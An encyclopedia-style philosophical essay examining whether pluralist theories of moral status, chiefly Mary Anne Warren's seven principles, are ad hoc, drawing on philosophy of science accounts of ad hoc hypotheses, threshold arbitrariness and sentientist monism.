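# The objection that pluralist theories of moral status are ad hoc

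## Moral status, its grounds, and theories that list several

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons or duties concerning how they treat it. Some writers call this moral standing or moral considerability. Disputes about abortion, euthanasia, animal experiments and the protection of wild species often depend on which beings have moral status and why. Many theories base moral status on a single property, such as the capacity to feel or the capacity to reason, while pluralist theories base it on several.

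Kicking a dog for fun makes it suffer, and its suffering is a reason not to kick it, whoever owns the dog and whether or not anybody sees. In *Moral Status*, Mary Anne Warren (1997) asks whether it is wrong to grind a stone into powder merely for amusement. She supposes, in a passage that the blog post *Mary Anne Warren on Moral Status* (2007) quotes, that most people would say no, unless, for instance, the stone holds fossils that scientists could study or carries memories for its owner. Even then, the wrong is to people, and nobody owes anything to the stone.

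The words "for its own sake" matter because people can have good reasons to treat a thing well even if it has no moral status. 後藤 (Goto, 2002), in *中絶問題へのウォレンの多元論的アプローチについて*, a Japanese study of Warren's theory, gives the example of what a friend has left in your care. Selling the friend's furniture wrongs the friend, but selling the friend's baby wrongs the baby as well. Immanuel Kant argued against cruelty to animals on the ground that it might lead people to mistreat other humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, such a reason does not establish that the animal has moral status, since it concerns the humans who might suffer later.

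### Who has it, why, and what follows

It helps to keep apart who has moral status, what gives it to them, and what they can claim on the strength of it.

Almost everybody now grants moral status to adult humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people outside philosophy also grant the highest degree of moral status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. They agree much less about fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness, and great apes. Environmental ethicists also ask whether trees, species, ecosystems and mountains have moral status.

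The ground of a being's moral status is the property that gives it that status. A ground differs from the evidence that it is present. When researchers put a noxious chemical on the lips of fish, the fish behave as animals in pain do, and they do so less after a dose of morphine. DeGrazia and Millum, in a bioethics chapter also titled *Moral Status*, cite this behaviour as a sign that fish can feel pain. If fish do have moral status, the candidate for its ground is their sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and the behaviour is only evidence of that sentience.

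Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree "full moral status". All who use the term take it to include a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it. Some add a strong reason to help it, and a few add a strong reason to treat it fairly. At lower degrees, there might be a strong reason not to kill a dog but only a very weak one not to kill a fish. A fingernail has no moral status, so no one needs a reason to clip it and throw it away.

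These answers can vary independently. Two people may agree that a dog has moral status because it is sentient, but disagree about whether it has a right to life or only a claim to have its pain weighed against other pains. One also cannot infer a being's moral status from the strength of a duty to it. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's child because he has a special obligation to his own, even though both children have the same moral status.

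### One ground or several

Monism about grounds is the view that exactly one property confers moral status. DeGrazia and Millum are monists who hold that all and only sentient beings have moral status, because only sentient beings have interests and nobody has a good justification for ignoring a being's interests. They also think that persons have rights that the simplest sentient animals lack, because persons understand themselves as having a continuing life story. They are still monists, because this self-understanding affects what a being may claim, while sentience alone determines whether it has moral status.

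Pluralism about grounds is the view that two or more properties are each sufficient for moral status. If the properties are A, B and C, a being has moral status if and only if it has at least one of them. A property on the list is not necessary as long as some beings lack it but have one of the others. Adding a property to the list can therefore extend moral status to more beings but cannot exclude any. If a theory instead required all three properties together, adding another could only exclude beings.

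The difference matters most when someone wants to deny that a thing has moral status. Wetlesen (1999) explains in *The Moral Status of Beings who are not Persons* that if a property is necessary for moral status, a thing that lacks it has no moral status. If the property is merely sufficient, one must also show that the thing has no other sufficient property. A monist about sentience can therefore deny moral status to a stone just by showing that it isn't sentient, while a pluralist must rule out every property on the list.

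A single ground of moral status can have more than one part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Boonin proposes that a being has full moral status if it has both a future like ours and present conscious desires that only that future can satisfy. Together these form one sufficient condition, and a theory can list others alongside it.

### How Warren arrived at a list

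Warren's early work relied on the single idea of personhood. In a 1973 paper on abortion she argued that a strong right to life belongs to persons, and that the central traits of persons are consciousness (above all the capacity to feel pain), developed reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate, and a concept of oneself. She held that a fetus is not a person and concluded that any legal restriction on abortion violates women's rights. Goto attributes Warren's move away from this view to the influence of women's studies and environmental ethics. By 1997 Warren thought that every theory with a single criterion gets some cases right and others badly wrong, and she argues this for each theory in turn in four chapters of *Moral Status*.

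Warren begins with life. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and theologian, held that people have an unlimited responsibility toward everything that lives, because every organism has a will to live. Warren calls this the "Life Only" view. She sees no reason to think a bacterium has a will, and she thinks nobody could live by the equality Schweitzer preached. The blog essay *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* quotes her argument that a society that took killing microbes as seriously as homicide would ruin its health, and one that took homicide as lightly as killing microbes would succumb to violence. Schweitzer conceded that people must kill to survive. But as Bělohrad explains in a Czech review of the book, Schweitzer still considered this killing wrong, so people would commit countless wrongs merely by looking after their own health.

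Peter Singer's "Sentience Only" view gives equal weight to the comparable interests of every being that can feel. It leaves out plants, species and ecosystems, and it takes too little account of the bonds between particular beings. Warren shares the worry that equal consideration of interests is too weak to replace human rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would produce more good. Her own objection is that the view makes even cleaning a house or ploughing a field hard to justify. Singer drew the boundary of sentience to exclude insects and molluscs, but she thinks any animal that moves about and has a reasonably developed nervous system probably feels pleasure and pain.

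Theories that base moral status on personhood grant it too narrowly or too broadly, depending on how they define a person. Kant required rational moral agency, the capacity to govern one's conduct by moral reasons, which left infants and many people with mental disabilities without full status and animals with none. Tom Regan, the animal rights philosopher, required only that a being be a "subject of a life", with perceptions, desires and some sense of the future, and he thought any normal mammal over a year old would qualify. Warren objects that people would then have to protect deer from wolves and could hardly justify getting rid of rats. She thinks a compromise between Kant and Regan will not help, because people want a standard that every human being meets and no rat does, and she believes no such standard exists.

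All these theories base moral status on a being's own properties, but others base it only on the being's relations. J. Baird Callicott ties status to membership and role in a social or biological community, which includes plants, species and rivers but gives outsiders little protection. According to Goto, Warren replies that if imported pets escape, breed and damage the local ecosystem, Callicott's theory gives no reason to house them in a zoo or even to kill them painlessly. Nel Noddings bases all obligation on relationships of care, and Warren answers that human empathy is too unreliable a basis. People also need some guidance on how to treat those with whom they form no such relationship.

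Warren accepts that each intrinsic property matters to moral status but denies that it is the only one that does. In her view, being alive and being sentient are each sufficient for some moral status but not for full status, while moral agency is sufficient but not necessary for full status. She calls these revised positions "Life Plus", "Sentience Plus" and "Personhood Plus". From the relational theories she takes the idea that social and ecological ties can also matter, though they are not all that matters.

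### The seven principles

The theory that results has three principles resting on intrinsic properties and four resting on relations.

| Principle | What it requires | What it rests on | Ranking clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for Life | Do not kill or harm living organisms without good reason | Being alive | The reason must not violate 2–7 |
| 2. Anti-Cruelty | Do not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless an important goal leaves no other feasible way | Sentience | The goal must be consistent with 3–7, and must matter to humans or to others whose status is higher than sentience alone can give |
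| 3. Agent's Rights | Grant moral agents full and equal basic rights, including life and liberty | Moral agency | None |
| 4. Human Rights | Grant the same rights to humans who are capable of sentience but not of moral agency | Membership in human society | Within the limits of their own capacities and of 3 |
| 5. Ecological | Give living things that are important to their ecosystem more status than their intrinsic properties would; species and habitats may also qualify | Ecological role | Within the limits of 1–4 |
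| 6. Interspecific | Do likewise for animals that belong to a mixed community with humans | Membership in that community | Within the limits of 1–5 |
| 7. Transitivity of Respect | Respect other moral agents' attributions of moral status | Those attributions | Within the limits of 1–6, where feasible and morally permissible |

Agents' rights carry no ranking clause and rank highest. The last three principles raise a being's status only as far as the earlier ones permit, so a cat's place in a household cannot cancel a person's right to life. In principles 1 and 2, the clauses instead restrict what counts as an excuse, so a reason for clearing a field is not good enough if it involves violating someone's rights. Goto notes some confusion in the ordering, and principles 1 and 5 do limit each other. An excuse for harming an organism must respect principle 5, but principle 5 applies only within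 the limits of principle 1.

Moral status also has a ceiling. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, states the rule that status rises in proportion to a being's morally relevant properties up to a threshold, beyond which more of those properties make no difference. Two moral agents therefore have equal status even if one reasons far better than the other.

Bělohrad applies Warren's principles to the question of whether everyone ought to be vegetarian. Respect for life, the ban on cruelty and the ecological principle all support this, and perhaps respect for other people's attributions of moral status does too. Warren weighs these against the rights of people for whom meat has great nutritional, cultural or religious importance, such as Arctic communities that live by whaling, Maasai herders, children, the elderly and pregnant women. She rejects a universal ban and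 recommends that people eat less meat. On abortion, principles 1 and 7 cover a fetus that cannot yet feel, and principle 2 also applies once it can. The Human Rights Principle applies only from birth, and the pregnant woman's rights as an agent prevail throughout pregnancy.

Warren does not claim to derive the list from anything more basic. She calls the seven principles "implicit elements of common-sense morality". According to Goto, she thinks that they do not follow from empirical facts or the meanings of moral words, but that ordinary moral reasoning can defend each of them. She says that adopting the principle of respect for life takes "something more akin to spiritual conversion than to a logical deduction". Lovering describes her method as reflective equilibrium, in which one starts from confident judgments about cases, looks for principles that would make those judgments correct,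 and revises either a principle or a judgment when the two conflict.

The philosopher Mary Warnock, writing in Times Higher Education, welcomed Warren's use of multiple criteria because it "fits with how most people actually feel". She also quoted with approval Warren's remark about moral theory moving closer to common sense, but complained that Warren never says clearly how far she feels bound by what people already believe. Warnock misstates the theory when she describes the criteria as factors none of which is sufficient alone. On Warren's view, being alive is sufficient for some moral status, and moral agency is sufficient for full moral status.

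Some pluralist theories are shorter than Warren's, which has seven principles. The philosophers Giacomo Floris and Andreas Mogensen each defend a theory with two grounds. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Global Bioethics reviews five candidates (human species membership, personhood, sentience, being a living thing with ends of its own, and membership in the biotic community) and suggests that an account with several criteria and several levels of status may be the most convincing. Warren's seven principles also contain fewer than seven independent grounds. The Interspecific Principle strengthens a status that pets and farm animals already have as living, sentient creatures, and the Human Rights Principle covers only humans who are capable of sentience. The Ecological Principle raises the status of some organisms, but it can also act as an independent ground by giving status to species and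 habitats, which are not themselves alive.

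## What the objection says and what "ad hoc" means

Warren offers her seven principles without deriving them from anything more basic, so a reader may wonder why there are seven, and why these seven. Critics of pluralism think that such questions have no good answer. Their argument runs like this:

1. A theory of moral status should explain why each ground on its list confers moral status.
2. It should also explain why these grounds, and no others, are on the list.
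3. A list that a theorist has put together to fit our verdicts about particular beings explains neither.
4. Pluralist theories are lists of this kind.
5. So pluralist theories record our verdicts without explaining them.

A theorist could satisfy premise 1 but not premise 2. She might have excellent accounts of why suffering matters and why autonomy matters, but not answer the selection question of why being alive is missing from her list. She could also answer only the selection question, for instance by admitting all and only the properties that most people treat as grounds. That rule determines what goes on the list but doesn't explain why any of it matters. The objection counts against an actual theory only if premise 4 is true of it, and critics have to show this theory by theory, since a list can be long for good reasons.

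Critics also accuse pluralists of overgeneration (giving moral status to things that seem to lack it) and of double counting (counting one morally relevant fact twice). Neither charge depends on whether anyone can explain the list of grounds. Schweitzer's theory has one ground and a stated rationale, yet Warren complained that it put bacteria on a level with people. A theorist who tailored her list to our verdicts would remove any ground that let in the wrong things, so the better she tailored it, the less her theory would overgenerate. Double counting can occur even when every ground is well explained, if two of them pick out the same fact. In the doctoral thesis *Re-evaluating the moral status of the embryo and pre-sentient fetus*, which builds on Warren's work, Suffield (2020) answers "lacks principle" and "too inclusive" as separate challenges.

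### The charge against Warren's list

The 2007 blog post *Mary Anne Warren on Moral Status* makes the charge bluntly. It compares theories of moral status to gerrymandering, which is drawing electoral districts so that the favoured party wins. Even theories with one criterion look somewhat gerrymandered to the blogger, but the danger grows "exponentially" when there are several. The blogger writes that the more principles a theorist has, "the more ad hoc it seems to have these and only these principles".

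The number of possible pluralist theories grows exponentially with the number of candidate properties. Lovering lists fourteen properties that philosophers have proposed as relevant to moral status, from sentience and memory to membership in a biological community. Fourteen possible theories use just one of these properties, while 2¹⁴ − 14 − 1 = 16,369 use two or more as alternative grounds, not counting different ways of ranking the grounds or adding exceptions to them. With that much choice, a theorist can find a list to fit many different sets of verdicts, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the list is right.

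The blogger suspects two principles. Principle 6, which gives extra status to animals in mixed communities with humans, looks like something Warren added for the sake of pets. Principle 4 gives human beings who can feel but cannot act as moral agents the same rights as agents. The blogger doubts that most people would find this wording natural, and thinks Warren chose it so that infants and patients in a temporary coma have a right to life while abortion stays unrestricted. The only evidence for these guesses about Warren's motives is the wording. The worry behind them is more serious. Ranking beings by moral status sorts them into something like castes, with moral agents on top deciding when the others count. People have often done this out of prejudice, so the blogger wants some assurance that personal opinion is not being presented as common sense. The blogger proposes dropping the notion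 of moral status and studying the patterns of moral reasoning it stands for, rather than adopting a single criterion.

Bělohrad presses much the same charge in an academic review. He says that Warren compares a theory's verdicts with our intuitions, finds that its criterion does not fit some of them, demotes the criterion to a merely sufficient condition and adds it to her own list. She then adds another criterion for each intuition still unaccounted for. He asks why anyone should formulate principles this way when the intuitions alone would do. He also thinks this procedure reveals a single hidden criterion, that a thing has moral status if and only if a community of persons agrees, going by its intuitions and feelings, that the thing deserves some protection. Moral status would then be a privilege that people grant, sometimes temporarily, as when a species has it only while it is endangered.

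The hidden criterion objection confuses what gives a being moral status with the evidence that it has that status. Warren can use shared intuitions to learn that a dog has moral status and still hold that its sentience gives it that status. Her principles can also lead to conclusions that intuitions alone could not. She reaches her advice to eat less meat by weighing several principles against one another, and many of her readers will not have started with that view. The complaint about the routine is harder to answer. According to Bělohrad, Warren's defence is that simplicity is not always the most important thing in a theory. That is true, but the number of principles in a theory does not settle whether they are well supported.

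Mary Warnock complained in Times Higher Education that Warren leaves it unclear how far common sense binds her. Warren sometimes warns against straying too far from common sense and elsewhere worries about "rampant human chauvinism". Unless readers know which intuitions she would give up, they cannot easily tell whether any of her principles has ever corrected one.

### What makes an addition ad hoc

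*Ad hoc* is Latin for "to this", and an ad hoc committee is one set up for a particular purpose. Philosophers of science have argued about what more the phrase means as a criticism. Karl Popper thought that science advances when scientists expose theories to refutation, and he worried that they could rescue any theory by adding a hypothesis. He considered a rescuing hypothesis ad hoc if it could be tested only on the evidence it was meant to explain. His follower Imre Lakatos distinguished three senses, in which a hypothesis is ad hoc if it makes no new predictions, if no observation has confirmed its new predictions, or if it does not belong to the research programme's plan for developing the theory.

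The standard example comes from physics. Physicists once thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley could not detect any effect of the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel, just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz later admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". Samuel Schindler points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018) that Popper's criterion does not capture what bothered people here, because the contraction hypothesis had a further testable consequence. The Kennedy–Thorndike experiment eventually refuted the hypothesis.

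Many philosophers have therefore said that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it lacks independent support, meaning evidence other than the evidence that prompted it. Schindler argues that a hypothesis can lack independent support without being ad hoc, and can be ad hoc despite having it. In the 1840s two astronomers postulated a new planet solely to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They had no other evidence until observers found Neptune, yet nobody at the time seems to have thought the hypothesis improper. A creationist, by contrast, might explain awkward fossils as God's playful writing in stone. Every fossil found later will also fit this idea, so its support keeps growing, but the idea remains just as contrived. Schindler concedes that one might require a different kind of support, not just more fossils.

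His own account is based on coherence. A hypothesis added to save a theory from troublesome data is ad hoc if the data are evidence for it but neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. For example, Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the sun, and Venus never more than 47. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, and just stipulated that the centres of these two epicycles stay on the line between the Earth and the sun. In Copernicus's system, both planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear far from the sun. Newtonian mechanics likewise gave astronomers a reason to expect a planet beyond Uranus, so the Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc even when it was first proposed.

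An ad hoc hypothesis may still be true. Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete packets to fit measurements of radiation from hot bodies. He was unhappy about it, and physicists spent decades looking for a theory that would justify it. Similarly, critics who show that a list of grounds for moral status is ad hoc have found a missing justification that somebody may later supply, but they have not shown that any item on the list is false.

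Schindler's definition covers only hypotheses that rescue a theory from observations, which leaves out most of philosophy. Jeroen Smid's *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* offers a definition that covers philosophy too. A solution is ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or has no good explanation behind it, and it is reasonable to demand both. Smid's example is the theory that all bread nourishes. At least five people died after eating bread in the French village of Pont Saint-Esprit. A defender of the theory could reply that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village in that month. The exception is correct, and any acceptable theory has to allow for it, but it is ad hoc because it doesn't explain the deaths. An explanation would be that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison.

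Lists of grounds are very similar. Principle 4 may be right that infants have full moral status, just as the exception for the village's bread is right. A critic who calls it ad hoc means that it only repeats what we already believed about infants. Smid maintains that "ad hoc" means roughly the same in every field, while Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, thinks that even scientists don't share one concept of it. This disagreement matters little for moral theories, since Popper's version would make all of them ad hoc. Nobody can test by experiment, for example, whether being alive confers moral status.

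### Long lists, unexplained grounds and arbitrary lines

Votsis mentions a suggestion by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober that simpler hypotheses are less ad hoc, which would count against any pluralist theory from the outset. Smid gives a good counterexample from set theory. Early set theorists assumed that every description defines a set, but Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. One could reply that every description defines a set except where this leads to a contradiction. This single general rule deals with every such paradox, but it is blatantly ad hoc. Similarly, anybody can compress a list of grounds for moral status into one criterion, such as "being a thing that common sense protects", but the compressed theory will explain no more than the list did. Exceptions, on the other hand, need not be ad hoc. Under Hooke's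 law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law breaks down beyond an elastic limit that varies between materials, and engineers do not find these exceptions contrived.

A ground may also lack a further explanation without being ad hoc. On Smid's definition, a ground is ad hoc only if it is reasonable to ask for such an explanation, and people disagree about when it is. Critics have complained that mathematicians picked the standard axioms of set theory merely to avoid paradoxes. George Boolos answered with a picture of sets as forming in stages, with each set containing only sets from earlier stages. This picture makes sense of most of the axioms, though he granted that the axiom of replacement does not follow from it. Penelope Maddy thinks it is enough that the axioms are simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, consistent. A pluralist could follow Boolos and look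 for a conception of moral status that yields the list of grounds, or follow Maddy and deny that basic grounds need explaining.

Critics also call theories arbitrary because of where they set the threshold for moral status. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, start by noting that most proposed grounds come in degrees. If a being needs autonomy to degree 5, someone can ask why degree 4 is not enough. This differs from Singer's complaint that membership of the human species is the wrong property, since people can agree on the property and still have no reason for the cut-off.

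Many philosophers answer that such thresholds are only vague. Three is clearly too young to vote and thirty clearly old enough, and the law has to pick some age in between. Floris and Timmer reply that a vague zone has its own edges, and that theorists treat beings on either side of an edge very differently even though they may differ by almost nothing. Properties that a being either has or lacks do not remove the difficulty. Being alive, for example, depends on a set of simpler abilities, such as producing energy and keeping one's internal state stable, and a theorist still has to explain why this set is enough and a slightly different one is not. Shelly Kagan proposes that any degree of autonomy confers some status. But then he has to say where autonomy begins, and philosophers have nothing like the physics that explains why water freezes at zero degrees.

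Floris and Timmer conclude that theorists should accept arbitrary thresholds but make less depend on them. Crossing a threshold should raise a being's status only moderately, and large differences in status should depend mainly on how far beings are from it. They think anyone who accepts this must give up either the claim that all persons are equal or the claim that persons rank well above other animals. If they are right, the problem affects a monist about sentience as much as it does Warren. A pluralist may have more thresholds to set, but that is no objection to the choice of properties.

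### Testing principles 6 and 4

Together, the accounts of ad hocness suggest a test for any item on a list. An item passes if the rest of the theory, or what we have reason to believe about morality anyway, supports it over a rival that would give a different verdict. This support must be independent of the verdict that led the theorist to add the item, and it must help to explain that verdict. Further verdicts of the same sort do not count as support, for the same reason that more fossils did not help the creationist. It also does not matter that Warren added a principle after she noticed a gap, since astronomers postulated Neptune after they noticed a discrepancy in Uranus's orbit.

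Principle 7, on respecting other agents' attributions of moral status, is clearly not ad hoc. Wetlesen calls it redundant because it follows from the respect that people owe one another, and a principle has all the support of whatever it follows from.

Principle 6 has some support apart from the belief that pets matter more than their wild cousins. People have bred domestic animals to depend on them, and Wetlesen would weigh the special obligations that people have taken on through domestication when there is a conflict. This reason applies to pigs and cattle as well as pets. Bělohrad opens his review by asking why our culture condemns killing and eating a dog but not a pig. If Warren had written the principle only to please pet owners, it would be odd for it to group pigs with dogs.

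This reason, however, supports a stronger duty rather than a higher moral status. Wetlesen argues that an organism's membership in an endangered species can strengthen our duties to it without raising its moral status, which he bases on the organism's own properties alone. The same seems true of domestic animals. A man who abandons his own dog probably does something worse than a stranger who walks past a stray, but the two dogs matter equally. So principle 6 has independent support as a claim about what people owe to the animals they keep, but much less as a claim about moral status, and the blogger has a point there.

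Principle 4 includes infants and severely disabled humans, and it is restricted to humans who have been born. These two parts need separate treatment. Warren concedes that intrinsic properties alone cannot give infants and severely disabled humans full moral status, so she adds practical reasons, which are a different kind of support from the bare verdict about infants. She says that few of us could hope to live well without the entitlements of full status. Lovering raises two objections to such reasons. First, by Warren's own definition, a being with moral status matters in its own right and not merely because protecting it benefits others, so a benefit to others cannot be what gives it that status. Second, a racist could use the same pattern of argument to grant full status to white infants alone, on the ground that this would help white people to flourish. The principle of agents' rights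 blocks this argument for adults, who are moral agents whatever their race, but not for infants, who are not moral agents.

Warren could reply to the racist that agents of every race have equal rights on her theory, so a practical argument has to consider all of them, including the parents of the infants he would exclude. The objection from her definition is harder to answer. Practical reasons may show that people do well to treat infants as having full status, but that would not explain why infants have it.

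The restriction to the born has weaker support. A newborn and a fetus shortly before birth have much the same capacities, so any difference in moral status has to come from membership in human society. Membership fits the rest of the theory, since principles 5 and 6 also rest on belonging to a community, but the idea of membership doesn't imply that it begins at birth. Suffield names relationship, along with life, genetic potential and function, as a criterion that helps to give even an embryo a minimal moral status. Wetlesen would replace principle 4. He thinks that humans who cannot act as moral agents may still have the underlying capability, in which case their rights come from the same source as everyone else's. This would be much firmer support, but it is hard to see why such a capability should begin at birth either.

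Warren may not need the line at birth to permit abortion. Principle 4 holds only within the limits of agents' rights, so a pregnant woman's right to liberty would arguably prevail even if the principle covered fetuses. The same right would not permit anyone to kill a newborn whom others could care for. Dropping the line would make the principle look less contrived, but Warren would then have to explain why it ranks agents above humans to whom it grants "the same moral rights".

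Warren's best general reply rests on her method, reflective equilibrium. Nobody can test moral principles without relying on judgments about cases. Lovering himself argues against Warren by imagining a being whose morally relevant capacities are millions of times greater than ours, and asking whether harming it would be no worse than harming one of us. If judgments about cases are the only evidence available, a principle that fits many judgments of different kinds has more support than any one of them could give it.

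This is a fair defence of the principles of respect for life, the ban on cruelty and agents' rights. Each covers a very wide range of cases, and each comes from a rival theory whose defenders had their own arguments for that ground of moral status. A judgment that almost everyone shares can also support including infants. The method gives little support for drawing a line at birth, because people who agree about newborns disagree about late fetuses, and conflicting judgments cannot lend a principle much support.

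## Whether each ground needs a further explanation

The objection requires explanations in its first two premises, but a critic of Warren's list might want any of several kinds. The critic might want a reason why being alive confers moral status, whatever else does, a single account from which it follows that life, sentience and agency all confer it, or a reason why the list ends where it does. Monists also have trouble meeting some of these demands.

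### Why a ground counts at all

Any theory that someone can write down contains at least one claim that the theory does not derive from anything else. Suppose someone asks a theorist why it is wrong to kick a dog for fun. She can answer that it hurts the dog, and that pain is bad for the dog. The person can then ask why what is bad for a dog should give anybody else a reason to do anything. At some point she has to stop answering, because if she gave a new reason every time, she would never finish, and if she returned to an earlier one, she would be arguing in a circle.

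The philosopher S. Matthew Liao, who has proposed a ground of his own, argues that if someone asks why sentient beings have rights, replying that pain is bad does not seem to be an independent argument. *The Moral Status of Animal Suffering* (Cato Unbound, 2020) raises this kind of question in reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that animals matter morally because they can feel pleasure and pain. The essay accepts that all mammals are sentient but calls it "not obvious" what this implies about their moral status. Saying that pain is bad would not persuade the essay's author, who rejects that starting point.

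Philosophers have a similar dispute about well-being, which is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, defends a list of six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He distinguishes theories of which things are good for people from theories of why those things are good for them. For example, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people, is a theory of the first kind, with one item on its list.

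When critics call his list of things that are good for us arbitrary, Fletcher asks what the hedonist could say about why pleasure is good for us, and doubts that there is any informative answer. The rival theory that things are good for us because we desire them seems to go deeper, but its defenders have just as much trouble explaining why desiring something makes it good for us. Fletcher grants that a deeper explanation is better, other things being equal, but replies that "all explanation stops somewhere". A deeper theory can also have implausible implications. If fulfilling any desire is good for us, then a woman who wants there to be life on some distant planet is better off if there is, even if she never finds out.

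Pluralists about moral status can give the same reply, but it doesn't let them stop explaining wherever they like. Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency. It need not be a moral agent, or even have the potential to become one, as long as the relevant genes are active and working together. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, imagines a child called Betsy, who is conscious but can never be a moral agent because of genetic damage. Doctors tell her parents that the damage lies outside the genes for moral agency, so on Liao's account she has rights. Months later they admit that they mixed up two test results and that Betsy lacks one of the relevant genes. Her abilities and prospects haven't changed, yet Liao's account no longer gives her rights. Liao could add another sufficient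 condition to cover Betsy, since he never claimed that his was necessary. Grau replies that the new condition would have to be plausible in its own right and not make the genetic one redundant.

Grau also argues more generally that the genes are valuable because they normally produce moral agency. The evidence is that Liao would grant moral status to a machine whose hardware and software did the same job. If Grau is right, Liao's explanation stops too early, at something whose importance depends on something else. "Pain is bad for whoever feels it" is a better place to stop, because it is hard to name anything else that the badness of pain depends on. Warren's line at birth is a bad place to stop, since few people think that leaving the womb matters in itself.

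### What monists say about sentience

Some monists also think sentience needs a further explanation as a ground of moral status. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025) defends the view that all and only sentient beings have moral status, but his main question is why sentience confers it. He uses "sentience" for any conscious experience, including experience that feels neither good nor bad. He rejects two explanations and argues for a third.

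One explanation is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. The philosopher David Chalmers says something close to this. But some people's experience has no positive value overall. Van der Deijl-Kloeg imagines Constanze, whose illness has left her without pleasure and with just enough constant discomfort to cancel whatever value there is in being conscious. Another character, Peaks, has wonderful and horrendous experiences that exactly balance. If moral status depends on the value of one's experience, neither of them has moral status. Yet a doctor who could easily cure Constanze and did not bother would wrong her. A defender might say that Constanze has moral status because her life contained something good or bad before she fell ill. But then she would have none if she had been born with the illness, and van der Deijl-Kloeg thinks the doctor would have the same reason to treat her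 in that case.

Another explanation is that sentience gives a being the capacity for welfare, so that its life can go well or badly. Singer argues that if a being cannot suffer or enjoy anything, "there is nothing to be taken into account". But capacities can be more or less remote. A tree can grow leaves now, a sapling can do so once it has grown a little, and an acorn has the capacity only very remotely. If moral status requires an immediate capacity for welfare, Peaks has moral status but Constanze does not. If a remote capacity is enough, Constanze has moral status, but so do a frozen embryo and a computer program that engineers may one day make conscious. Nobody who believes that only sentient beings have moral status can accept that the embryo and the program have it.

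Van der Deijl-Kloeg considers a compromise, on which the capacity must lie in the being's own constitution. Constanze would qualify if the parts of her brain that produce good experiences were still intact. He objects with the case of El, a patient who has to stay awake during surgery. A drug could switch off the brain centres that make experiences feel good or bad, or surgeons could remove those centres and put them back afterwards exactly as they were. El's experience would be the same either way, but on the compromise view she would lose her moral status during the operation only if the surgeons removed the centres.

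His own explanation is that a conscious being always has a level of welfare, even if that level is zero. Having a level of zero differs from having no level, just as a pond at zero degrees has a temperature and the number seven does not. He asks us to choose between installing a module that would make a robot conscious and giving a therapy to a "Neutral", a being that is conscious but has never felt anything good or bad. Either choice would produce a subject whose experiences are good on balance. He thinks it would be unfair to pass over the Neutral, who already exists as a subject, while the robot has no "sake" for anyone to act for. His explanation also covers machines that store knowledge or beat the best human player at Go. They are no better off for it, because they have no level of welfare to raise.

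Patients under general anaesthetic are a problem for this view. They have no experiences, so for the moment they seem to have no level of welfare, but surgeons may not do whatever they like to them. Van der Deijl-Kloeg could reply that such patients keep the capacity for consciousness. He would then have to say how immediate the capacity must be, which is the question he uses against the capacity view. He might do better to assign a level of welfare to a life as a whole.

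It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, because the three accounts give different verdicts on Neutrals and on people like Constanze. A monist who merely asserts that sentience confers moral status has therefore not settled who has it. But van der Deijl-Kloeg also relies on a claim he does not derive, that a being's interests matter morally if and only if it has a level of welfare. His account takes the explanation one step further, perhaps to a claim that more people will accept. A pluralist who lists sentience can also borrow the positive half of this explanation, that having a level of welfare is enough for moral status, but she still lacks a comparable explanation for life, agency or anything else on her list.

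### One explanation or several

A critic may grant that each ground has a good explanation and still want a single account of them all. This wish has a respectable source in the philosophy of science, where some think that explaining things means unifying them. On this view, people understand the world better when they can derive many facts from a few kinds of premise, because they then accept fewer kinds of fact without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981). In a later essay, *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, he lists the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's physics among the standard examples of scientific explanation.

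Galileo found that all bodies fall with the same steady acceleration g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the distance fallen after time t is ½gt². Newton assumed that force equals mass times acceleration, and that the Earth, with mass M, attracts a body of mass m at distance r from its centre with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. If no other force matters, ma = GMm/r², so a = GM/r². The body's mass cancels out, and r hardly changes near the ground, so Galileo's law follows. The same equation applies to the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so its acceleration should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller. A stone falls 4.9 metres in the first second, so in one second the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres away from the straight line it would otherwise follow, and its orbit shows that it does. Anyone who had accepted the fall of stones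 and the path of the Moon as two basic facts can now derive both from the same premises.

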